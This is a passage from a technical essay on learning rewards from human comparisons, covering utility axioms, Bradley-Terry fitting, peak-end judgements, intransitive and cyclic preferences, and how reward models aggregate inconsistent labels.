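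- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when "A with chance α, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with chance α, otherwise C", for any α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The conditions hold if and only if some function u gives each trajectory a number such that the rater always prefers the lottery with the higher average value of u. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

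The score of slow delivery is then the chance p at which the rater would be indifferent between slow delivery for certain and a gamble that gives quick delivery with chance p and a dropped parcel otherwise. Continuity guarantees that p exists. Independence means that the rater is indifferent to replacing slow delivery with this gamble wherever it occurs. If p is 0.7, a policy that delivers quickly 20% of the time, slowly 50% and drops the parcel 30% is as good as a 55% chance of quick delivery and a 45% chance of a dropped parcel, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. Every policy is equivalent to some such gamble, and the rater prefers the policy whose gamble has the highest chance of quick delivery.

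### When there is a best policy

An optimal policy may exist without all four conditions. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) defines a policy as optimal if, after any history that could occur, no other policy offers a better lottery from then on. The paper shows that a total preorder (a complete and transitive preference between lotteries) does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

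In their counterexample, a robot acts twice, each time pressing a button or waiting. Between the two actions, a light turns green or red with equal probability. The rater wants as many presses as possible if it is certain that the robot waits first and the light then turns green, and as few as possible otherwise. At the start, the light's color is uncertain, so the best plan is never to press. But once the robot has waited and the light has turned green, the rater wants it to press, so no policy is best at both moments.

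Never pressing is still the best policy when judged only from the start, but the rater would want to change any policy halfway through. Comparing recordings would not reveal this, because the rater's ranking of single trajectories is complete and transitive.

The missing condition is consistency, a weaker form of independence. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that any total preorder with this property has an optimal policy if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite. The proof constructs the policy backwards, choosing the best last action for every history, then the best action before that, and so on to the start. Consistency ensures that improving one branch never makes the whole lottery worse.

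Since the result does not require continuity or full independence, an optimal policy can exist even when no reward function expresses the preferences. In one example, the rater considers the risk of some event unacceptable, so they prefer any policy that cannot cause it to any policy that can, and prefer a lower risk to a higher one. A policy with no chance of causing the event scores its average of u, and a policy that causes it with probability q > 0 scores βe<sup>q</sup>, where β is below every value of u. (Colaço Carr and colleagues allow any such β, but the example works only if β is negative, since a positive β would give a greater risk a higher score.) With β = −1 and u between 0 and 1, a 0.1% risk scores −1.001 and a 10% risk scores −1.105, while every policy with no risk scores at least 0.

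No reward function can express this preference. If an accident has a reward of −1,000, a poor delivery 0 and an excellent one 1, a policy that maximises average reward will accept any accident risk below 1 in 1,001 to turn a poor delivery into an excellent one. This rater would refuse any risk. In a single, fully known environment with finitely many possibilities, a large enough penalty would still lead to a policy that the rater considers optimal. But how large it must be depends on the environment, and no finite penalty is large enough for all environments. The designer in the medical example, who had to choose a finite penalty for a patient's death, has the same problem.

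These preferences are also rather extreme. When every available policy carries some risk, the rater considers only that risk. If the robot can avoid all risk by never leaving the depot, the rater prefers that it stay there.

Another example from Colaço Carr and colleagues ranks policies by one score and uses a second score only to break exact ties. This ranking satisfies independence but not continuity. It is close to the Hopper instructions with "roughly tied" changed to "exactly tied". Requiring an exact tie removes the cycle, but it also makes height almost irrelevant, because two policies will rarely have exactly the same average distance.

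### Reading strength of preference from mistakes

In the studies described so far, people compared recordings rather than gambles. A Bradley-Terry model still produces scores with definite gaps, and training averages those scores as if they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The gaps come from error rates. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the choice probabilities contain information about preference strength even though each label records only the winner.

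Treating this strength as an attitude to risk is an extra assumption, and it can easily be wrong. Suppose raters choose quick delivery over slow 73% of the time, and slow delivery over a dropped parcel 95% of the time. The gaps are 1.0 and 2.9, which puts slow delivery at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained robot is careful. Now suppose raters object to broken parcels just as much, but a badly placed camera often hides the damage, so they choose slow delivery over a dropped parcel only 62% of the time. That gap shrinks to 0.5, slow delivery falls to 0.33, and the robot takes more risk.

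Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a similar objection for language models, which have to do well across many prompts rather than many possible outcomes. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another slightly improves the responses to two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement 0.2. They prove that no training method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always select the best available model.

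Noisy answers contain more information than the winners alone, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that it is the wrong kind. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health advice to dangerous advice. A Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both pairs about the same gap, even though the difference in health advice matters more. Most data sets also contain only one answer per pair, so a reward model has to estimate the error rate from similar pairs.

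Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the stated payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Some of that advantage is expected, since only the first model was trained on payments. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that five dollars are worth exactly five times as much as one. Still, stating a payment lets people report the size of the difference, which choosing between two responses does not.

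Marklund and Van Roy think engineers can do without both gambles and error rates, because a long segment can stand in for a lottery, with shares of time in place of probabilities. To find out what slow delivery is worth, an engineer could ask raters to compare a recording of ten slow deliveries with a recording of five quick deliveries and five dropped parcels. The raters need only choose their preferred recording more than half the time. But this works only if a rater regards dropping every second parcel as equivalent to a 50% risk of a drop on each delivery, and adds up everything that happens in a long recording.

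### From a score for the whole to rewards for steps

Suppose a cleaning robot has two steps and cleans either room x or room y in each. The rater wants both rooms cleaned, and so prefers xy and yx to xx and yy. These preferences are complete and transitive, and a score of 1 for xy and yx and 0 for xx and yy represents them exactly.

No fixed reward for each room can explain a rater who prefers xy, a segment that visits rooms x and y, to both xx and yy, which each stay in one room. Preferring xy to xx requires r(x) + r(y) > 2r(x), so r(y) > r(x). Preferring xy to yy requires r(x) + r(y) > 2r(y), so r(x) > r(y), which contradicts the first result. If raters choose xy equally often in the two comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model that sums the rewards fits best when r(x) = r(y). It then predicts a 50% chance of either choice for every pair, even though the raters clearly prefer xy.

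The usual remedy is to include more of the past in the state. If the reward can depend on which rooms are already clean, the robot gets 1 for cleaning a new room and 0 for cleaning the same room again. In the extreme case, the reward depends on the whole history, and any score for a complete trajectory can be given as the reward at the last step. But a reward that depends on more of the past takes more data to learn, and engineers have to know which parts of the past matter.

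Colaço Carr and colleagues identify exactly when a reward for each step is enough. Preferences between lotteries must depend only on how often each combination of state and action is expected to occur, possibly weighted by time, and must satisfy the four conditions when applied to those frequencies. The cleaning rater's preferences depend on more than these frequencies. A coin flip between xx and yy gives the same average time in each room as xy, so a reward for each room gives both options the same average total. But the rater prefers xy, which cleans both rooms for certain. Shares of time also cannot replace probabilities in this case.

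Even when a rater judges segments by adding up the rewards of their steps, the comparisons may not determine the individual rewards, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If a robot in the clips always reaches for a cup and then lifts it, any division of the total reward between reaching and lifting fits the comparisons equally well. A policy trained on the wrong division might keep reaching and never lift. In that paper's method, raters also record the reasons for their choices, and the reward model learns to predict those reasons.

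### Whether people add up moments

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) notes that using a sum of rewards assumes the rater assesses each step independently and then adds up the results accurately, weighting each equally. Psychologists have good evidence that people often don't judge this way.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept it in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most participants still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used for each. Seven minutes after the second trial, they asked each participant which trial he would rather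 repeat.

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, so anyone who added up the pain would choose the short one. But 22 of the 32 participants (69%) chose the long one, as did 24 of 37 in a second experiment, in which participants did not report their discomfort during the trials. Six participants thought the long trial was shorter and nine noticed no difference, but most correctly judged which was longer and seem to have given duration little weight.

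Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an experience by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. On a scale from 0 to 14, discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, the rule gives 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. Among the 21 participants whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. The 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly between the two trials.

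The peak-end rule gives each experience a single number, so preferences based on it are complete and transitive, but that number is not a sum of rewards over time. An engineer who assumed it was would have to infer that the last 30 seconds had a positive reward, and a policy trained on that reward would prolong the discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the participants would have chosen the slowly warming water over a dry towel after the first minute.

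The cold-water participants judged their own pain, whereas a rater judges what happens to something else. An earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe is closer to a rater's task. Participants saw discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. The peak and the end together explained 94% of the variance in the judgements, and duration added only 3%.

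The broader literature supports the neglect of duration more clearly than it supports a special role for the peak and the end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and overall judgements. The plain average of all the moments did about as well, while the effect of duration was close to zero. For reward models, the difference between averaging and adding matters only when clips differ in length or the policy can choose how long an episode lasts. If two clips have the same length, the one with the higher average also has the higher sum, so a rater who averages makes the same choice as one who adds.

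How engineers ask the question may also matter. Scharbert and colleagues (2025), in the *European Journal of Personality*, found that the effects of peaks and endings on judgements of well-being depended on whether the question was general or specific. In the 2021 paper on tree-structured rewards, the researchers showed short videos side by side, hoping to reduce the influence of endings. This is a sensible precaution, but they did not test whether it worked.

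Ariely and Loewenstein list many settings in which people prefer sequences that improve, including payments, holidays, television advertisements and queues. A rater might likewise prefer a robot that stumbles and then recovers to one that walks well and then stumbles, even if the steps add up to the same total. The rater may not be adding up the steps, or may be taking into account that the recovered robot is in a better position for whatever comes next, which a good V would reflect. Knox and colleagues found that people favoured segments in which the van's position improved more, which fits either explanation. Researchers could separate the two by having people compare clips that end in the same state. V would then cancel, so foresight could not explain a remaining preference for the clip that improved.

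## Whether human comparisons are transitive

One cycle in a rater's answers does not show that the rater's preferences are circular, because people often change their answer when they see the same pair twice. To test transitivity, researchers have to restate it as a condition on how often a rater picks each option. They have proposed several such conditions, some much stricter than others.

### Transitivity when answers vary

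Let p(A, B) be the probability that a rater picks A over B, averaged over both positions on the screen. Suppose a rater picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. If those first two rates are 60% and 70%, moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller rate, 60%, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger, 70%.

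The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter because it fixes the third rate exactly. The logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals the difference between their scores. Score differences add up, so the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p(A,C)}{p(C,A)}=\frac{p(A,B)}{p(B,A)}\times\frac{p(B,C)}{p(C,B)}$$

Here the odds are 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, so the rater must pick A over C 78% of the time, no more and no less. The same condition can be written as a product:

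$$p(A,B)\,p(B,C)\,p(C,A)\;=\;p(B,A)\,p(C,B)\,p(A,C)$$

If the three answers are independent, the left side is the probability of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Bradley-Terry therefore allows cycles, but only by chance, and each cycle is as likely as its reverse.

Raters' choices can easily satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the product condition. Suppose replies A and B are identical except for a spelling mistake in B, and C is a different reply of about the same quality. Raters pick A over B 95% of the time, B over C 50% and A over C 52%. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, but both strong transitivity and the product condition require 95% for A over C. The actual rate is only 52% because raters notice the mistake when it is the only difference and hardly care about it otherwise.

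The three rates in this example can arise without any rater having circular preferences. They would arise if 48% of raters ranked the replies C, A, B, 45% ranked them A, B, C, 5% ranked them B, A, C, and 2% ranked them A, C, B. Rates that fail the product condition do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but this failure is not evidence of a cycle.

### Four sources of cycles

Random error is the simplest source of cycles. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers for three items are cycles, so someone answering at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. Suppose a rater has the ranking A, B, C but gives the wrong answer on each pair with probability e. An error only on A against C produces one cycle, with probability e(1 − e)². Errors on only the other two pairs produce the reverse cycle, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is e(1 − e), which is 9% when e is 10% and 16% when e is 20%.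 These cycles disappear if the rater answers each pair many times and only the majority answer counts.

A rater may also change criteria from one pair to the next, like the one who compared returns when two segments shared a start state and regrets when they did not. This can produce a cycle that repeating the questions does not remove.

Pooling choices from different contexts can produce a cycle even when preferences are consistent within each context. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her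 ranking is consistent on any given day. Repeating the choices would not remove the cycle, but recording the day of each choice would. The same problem arises with clips if a rater imagines a different continuation on different occasions.

Pooling answers from different raters has the same effect as pooling answers from different days, so engineers can detect it only if they record who gave each answer.

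### Tversky's gambles

Most of the evidence on single raters comes from choices between gambles. The main experiment in Tversky's 1969 paper used five gambles, each with one prize. The chance of winning ranged from 7/24 to 11/24, and the gambles with better chances had smaller prizes. Eight students compared each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other pairs in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student picked it more than half the time, and looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Almost all the students produced at least one violation. The paper became the standard evidence that people have intransitive preferences.

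Regenwetter and his co-authors object to Tversky's use of the majority of a student's 20 answers. A student's preferences may change between answers, and the adviser's example shows that majorities can then form a cycle even if the student's preferences are transitive at every moment. Tversky had also picked the eight students from 18 volunteers because a screening task suggested that they were prone to intransitive choices.

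Their own test assumes that a person has some strict ranking on every occasion, although the ranking may change between occasions. Whenever the ranking puts A over B and B over C, it also puts A over C. The chance of the first two together is at least p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1, so A must beat C at least that often. This gives the triangle inequality:

$$p(A,B)+p(B,C)-p(A,C)\;\le\;1$$

The adviser's rates barely satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% violates it, because the last rate would have to be at least 80%. That person satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and the adviser violates it, so neither condition implies the other. With forced choices and at most five options, any set of rates that satisfies all the triangle inequalities can come from a mixture of rankings.

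Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by more than chance would explain. Among 107 data sets that pooled answers across participants, 12 broke an inequality. Four of these violations were significant, and about five would be expected by chance. The researchers also repeated Tversky's experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 unscreened students, which produced 54 data sets. Two of these had significant violations, both from the same student.

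These results show that the mixture model is hard to reject, which is weaker than showing that people are transitive. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass, because rates of 50% fit an equal mixture of all the rankings. One student in the replication produced 55 cycles in 200 triples, slightly more than coin tosses would, and still fitted the model. The researchers take this as a reason not to judge people by counting cycles, but it also shows that an erratic chooser can easily pass the test. The test rejected 77% of simulated data sets generated from choice rates outside the model. But the researchers drew those rates at random from the whole range, and a real person with one or two circular preferences and some noise would probably be closer to the model and harder to detect.

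### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum (2020) argues in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality can establish whether people's preferences are transitive, because both use only how often people choose each option in a pair. Suppose a third of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third have the reverse cycle, and the rest rank X first, Y second and Z third. Then people choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. These rates satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, even though two-thirds of people have circular preferences.

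Birnbaum's alternative is to ask for all three comparisons twice and analyze the three answers from each round together. If a cycle comes from random error, the same person will rarely produce it again. In his true-and-error model, each person has one true pattern of preferences, circular or not, that stays the same in both rounds, and each pair has its own error rate. Fitting the model gives an estimate of how many people hold each pattern.

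The data came from an experiment in which David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had 100 people choose between gambles in 11 triples, in two rounds. In one triple, X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. In the first round, 59 people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, and 26 of them gave the same three answers in the second round. Birnbaum estimates error rates of 26%, 10% and 12% on the three pairs. At those rates, a person with a consistent ranking would give this cycle twice at most 4% of the time, so 26 people in 100 is far more than errors alone would produce. Under the model, an estimated 51% of people really hold the cyclic preferences.

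The model fits that triple badly, with a misfit of 156 where about 53 would be normal. Two other triples are better evidence because their misfits, 68 and 66, were within the range of chance. Their estimated shares were 34% and 38%. The average estimated share across all 11 triples was 18%. Butler and Pogrebna designed the triples to provoke cycles, so this figure does not indicate how often people's preferences are circular in general. Their theory also predicted the opposite cycle, for which Birnbaum found much weaker evidence.

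In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) used the time people took to answer as evidence about their preferences. People generally choose faster when the choice is easier. Suppose that a rater's strength of preference between A and B varies from one occasion to the next. Each time, the rater picks whichever option it favours, and answers faster the stronger it is. The underlying preference is the average strength over many occasions.

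Counting choices can give the wrong answer about that average. If the strength is 1 in favour of A on 60% of occasions and 4 in favour of B on the other 40%, the rater usually picks A, although the average favours B by 1. The response times would reveal this, because the choices of B would be the quick ones. The researchers therefore credit a rater with a preference for A only if, within any time limit t, the rater has picked A at least as often as B:

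$$p(A,B)\,F_A(t)\;\ge\;p(B,A)\,F_B(t)\qquad\text{for every } t$$

F<sub>A</sub>(t) is the share of the choices of A that took no longer than t, and F<sub>B</sub>(t) is the same for B. A short time corresponds to a strong momentary preference. If the inequality holds, the rater's momentary preference for A exceeds any given strength at least as often as the preference for B does. The average preference must then favour A or neither option, however the noise is distributed.

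This also resolves the adviser's case. On each day, her strength of preference between two places is the difference between their scores, such as their distances from her classroom. The averages of these differences sum to zero around any cycle, because (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Changing moods or contexts therefore cannot produce a cycle in which every average is positive.

The Zurich group applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles:

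| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Choices for which the times revealed a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that were actual cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Share of majority cycles that the method confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The possible cycles range from triples to loops of five gambles. A majority cycle in the bottom row is one that violates weak stochastic transitivity. The method doesn't determine whether the unconfirmed cycles are genuine, so some of them may be.

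In the most frequent cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected their combined effect. In the larger experiment, a common cycle began with a 9/24 chance of winning $22.89. People gave up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, and then did so again. But when they compared the resulting gamble with the original, they preferred the original, which paid $2.54 more with a 2/24 lower chance of winning. In some common cycles in the smaller experiment, people instead chose a slightly larger prize at slightly worse odds three times in a row, then preferred the original gamble, with its smaller prize and better odds, to the last one they had chosen.

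Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain the cycles they found. This conclusion depends on their assumptions about noise and response time. A person who answers quickly whenever they notice a large prize, however strong or weak their preference, could pass the test for the wrong reason. Some of the cycles may also be due to sampling error. With 12 answers to a pair, the less popular gamble may have only four or five response times, which is very few for estimating a distribution.

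By January 2023, the date of the Zurich paper, both sides had evidence that most choices fit a ranking, but they still disagreed about the rest. In one reanalysis of the smaller experiment, intransitive models best described seven of the 30 people, while in another, an intransitive model fitted 14 of them well. A minority of people seem to have circular preferences between some options, mostly options that researchers had chosen to produce such preferences.

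It is unclear how far this extends to robot clips or chatbot replies. The gambles differ in small steps on two exact scales, and every gain on one scale comes with a loss on the other. The closest equivalent would be clips from successive versions of a policy, each a little faster and a little less upright than the last. Raters could prefer each version to the one before it and still prefer the first version to the final one.

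### Majorities that run in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet described the cycles that come from pooling raters in 1785, in a work on voting. Suppose raters fall into three groups of equal size, and each group has a different ranking of three responses:

| Share of raters | Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| One third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
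| One third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, two to one | B, two to one | C, two to one |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are transitive. This happens if one group of raters ranks three segments A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, a third ranks them C, A, B, and each group contains less than half of the raters. Any two groups then form a majority, so a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, for example, the majorities are 65%, 80% and 55%.

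Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles of this kind. The reward only has to give a higher number to whichever of two responses the majority prefers, with ties set aside. This requirement is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry formula's, since the sizes of the majorities do not matter. The result is the earlier theorem about when a score exists, applied to majorities instead of a single rater.

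If there is a majority preference between every two segments, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose the majority prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If it also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C instead, then A, C and D form one. Engineers who have a majority verdict on every pair therefore need to check only triples.

It is harder to say how often cycles occur. Liu and colleagues report that about 6% of cases with three responses contain a cycle, but this figure comes from a simulation. They drew the share of raters holding each of the six possible rankings at random from all possible combinations of shares, rather than estimating the shares from human data.

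The main theorems concern larger sets of responses. With at least three raters, the probability that n responses contain a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e<sup>−c₂n</sup>, for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one quickly as n grows. The simplest version assumes that every rater has a strict ranking and that all rankings are equally likely, a condition known as impartial culture.

If three raters each rank three responses, their rankings can combine in 6³ = 216 ways, 12 of which (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples. Under impartial culture, the triples are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)<sup>10</sup>, or 56%. With 300 responses, and so 100 triples, it falls to 0.3%. At least one cycle is then almost certain, though each triple still has only a 5.6% chance of being one. The theorem concerns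 whether a cycle exists somewhere in the set and doesn't measure the share of comparisons that cycles affect.

Impartial culture also rules out one response being better than another. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probability proportional to their weights. For three raters and three responses with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a cycle falls to 2.5%. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, it is about 1 in 14,000. The theorem requires all weights to stay between two fixed limits, so as the number of responses grows, many of them must be almost equally good.

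But the Luce model is a poor basis for concluding that rewards cannot represent human preferences. In a large population that follows it, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact share of people who prefer one response to another, with the weights as the responses' strengths. The population's majority preferences therefore contain no cycles, and a reward can represent them exactly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel of raters is an imprecise sample of that population. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, 67% of people prefer the first response to the second, 67% prefer the second to the third, and 80% prefer the first to the third. A large enough panel will almost always rank the three correctly.

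The theorem establishes that the verdicts of a few raters on many similar responses will almost certainly conflict with every ranking. Whether a whole population has circular majorities depends on whether its members disagree in the way Condorcet's groups do, which must be determined from data rather than from impartial culture or the Luce model.

### Cycle rates for segments and responses

Measured rates of intransitivity are hard to find for human comparisons of this kind, because most data sets don't include all three pairs of a triple. A typical record contains one prompt, two responses and one choice. Some projects have raters rank several responses at once, but a ranking can't contain a cycle, even though it implies a choice for every pair. Birnbaum makes this point about a ranking task that Butler and Pogrebna placed between their two rounds.

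*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a data set from the University of North Texas, looks more promising. It contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, which means that many questions have more than two answers. The paper tests for cycles but reports cycle rates only for AI judges.

Most of the human labels could not have contained a cycle. Judging by the sizes of the three sources, well over 90% come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts whose compilers inferred preferences from votes. They counted one comment as preferred to another if it appeared later and still had a higher score. If A is later and scores higher than B, and B is later and scores higher than C, then A is also later and scores higher than C, so these labels are transitive even if the voters' own preferences were not.

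For AI judges, Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two older judges on responses from four sets of three language models. They found cycle rates of 4–8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the latter a little below the 25% expected from random answers. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three models were about equally good. When Xu and colleagues averaged its judgements over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models. Newer AI judges may behave differently, and none of these figures is an estimate for people.

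A raw cycle rate for people would also need careful interpretation, because noisy answers can form cycles by chance. The answers in the three-day repeat test described earlier were about as noisy as if each person had a fixed favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time. With that much noise, 16% of triples would be cycles even if every person had a consistent ranking. If a study asked each question once and found cycles in 15% of triples, that result would therefore not be evidence against transitivity.

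Birnbaum's design, in which the same people judge all three pairs twice, would help distinguish real cycles from errors. If errors were independent between the rounds, only 1.7% of triples would show the same cycle both times by accident. Two hundred triples would take 1,200 judgements, or 2,400 if each pair were shown in both orders on the screen, which is about as many as Koo and colleagues collected to test the effect of position.

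## What a reward model learns from inconsistent comparisons

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model to cyclic comparisons doesn't produce an error. The procedure returns the scores that fit best overall, and engineers can train a policy on them as usual. These scores depend on both what the raters prefer and how often the engineers asked about each pair.

In this section's main example, raters compare three new responses to one prompt: A, B and C. They pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. These majorities form a cycle, so every ranking contradicts at least one of them.

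### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose each response i has its own score s<sub>i</sub>, and raters compare i with j n<sub>ij</sub> times. Whenever i beats j, the loss is log(e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>) − s<sub>i</sub>. Over all comparisons, this adds up to

$$L=\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\log\!\big(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}\big)\;-\;\sum_i W_i\,s_i$$

where W<sub>i</sub> is the number of comparisons that i won. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope with respect to every score is zero, which gives

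$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\;=\;W_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i, and the right side is the number i had. The best-fitting scores therefore predict each response's total wins correctly, but not necessarily its wins against each opponent.

With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 130 times out of 200, C wins 100 times and B wins 70 times. Scores of 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B reproduce these totals:

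| Choice | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

Every prediction is 20 points too low. The errors must be equal because the model's underestimate of A's wins against B has to balance its overestimate of A's wins against C, and the same holds for B's wins and for C's. The resulting ranking, A, C, B, agrees with the large majority for A over B but contradicts both of the smaller majorities, while the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one.

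The problem does not show up in the loss, because the labels affect the loss only through each response's total wins. A second group of raters might pick A over B 70% of the time, and C over B and A over C 60% of the time. Their preferences contain no cycle, and the Bradley-Terry formula describes them almost exactly. Yet they would produce the same totals as the first group, and therefore the same scores and the same average loss of 0.65.

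The model's accuracy is weak evidence of the cycle. The model picks the winner in 57% of the first group's comparisons, although its own probabilities imply 63%, but many other faults could cause such a gap. To find the cycle, engineers would have to compare predictions with answers for each pair, which requires many answers to each question.

### Why the ranking follows the average win rate

If raters compare every pair equally often, the scores rank the responses by average win rate. To see why, add an imaginary comparison of each response with itself, which it wins half the time. The predicted number of wins for a response with score s is then the sum of σ(s − s<sub>k</sub>) over all responses k. This sum is the same increasing function of s for every response, so a higher score means more predicted wins. Since predicted and observed wins are equal, a higher score also means more observed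 wins.

Ranking responses by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model learns this ranking from data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects the raters' answers but is not an input to the model, such as a rater's identity, mood or criterion. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for every response.

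Borda count can rank the majority's favourite second even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In an example from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, raters prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% and Y to Z 90%. X is the Condorcet winner because it beats both other options. But its average win rate is 60%, while Y's is 65% because Y beats Z so often. The reward model therefore ranks Y first.

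*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven of the comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else. Without green, blue beats red three to two. The winner depends on whether the data include a colour that nobody ranks first.

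The same example shows why raters might misreport their preferences, a weakness of Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If blue's three supporters falsely claim to prefer green to red, blue comes first because it still wins six comparisons, while green wins five and red only four.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where, as with the corrected medical error earlier, it matters how much the minority cares. Most users of an imagined college-admissions chatbot would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model gives this information a low score even though some students depend on it.

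They also trained reward models on Anthropic's public dialogue data, in which raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. These results are consistent with training averaging over a hidden criterion, but they do not test the Borda result directly, because raters judged each pair on only one criterion.

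### The same preferences, asked about differently

Engineers rarely compare every pair equally often. Suppose they still compare B with C and C with A 100 times each, but change how often they compare A with B. The condition on wins still holds, but pairs compared more often have more weight. C's score stays at 0, and the scores of A and B remain equal and opposite.

The scores matter because of what a policy does with them. Engineers who train language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard formula for the resulting policy:

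$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

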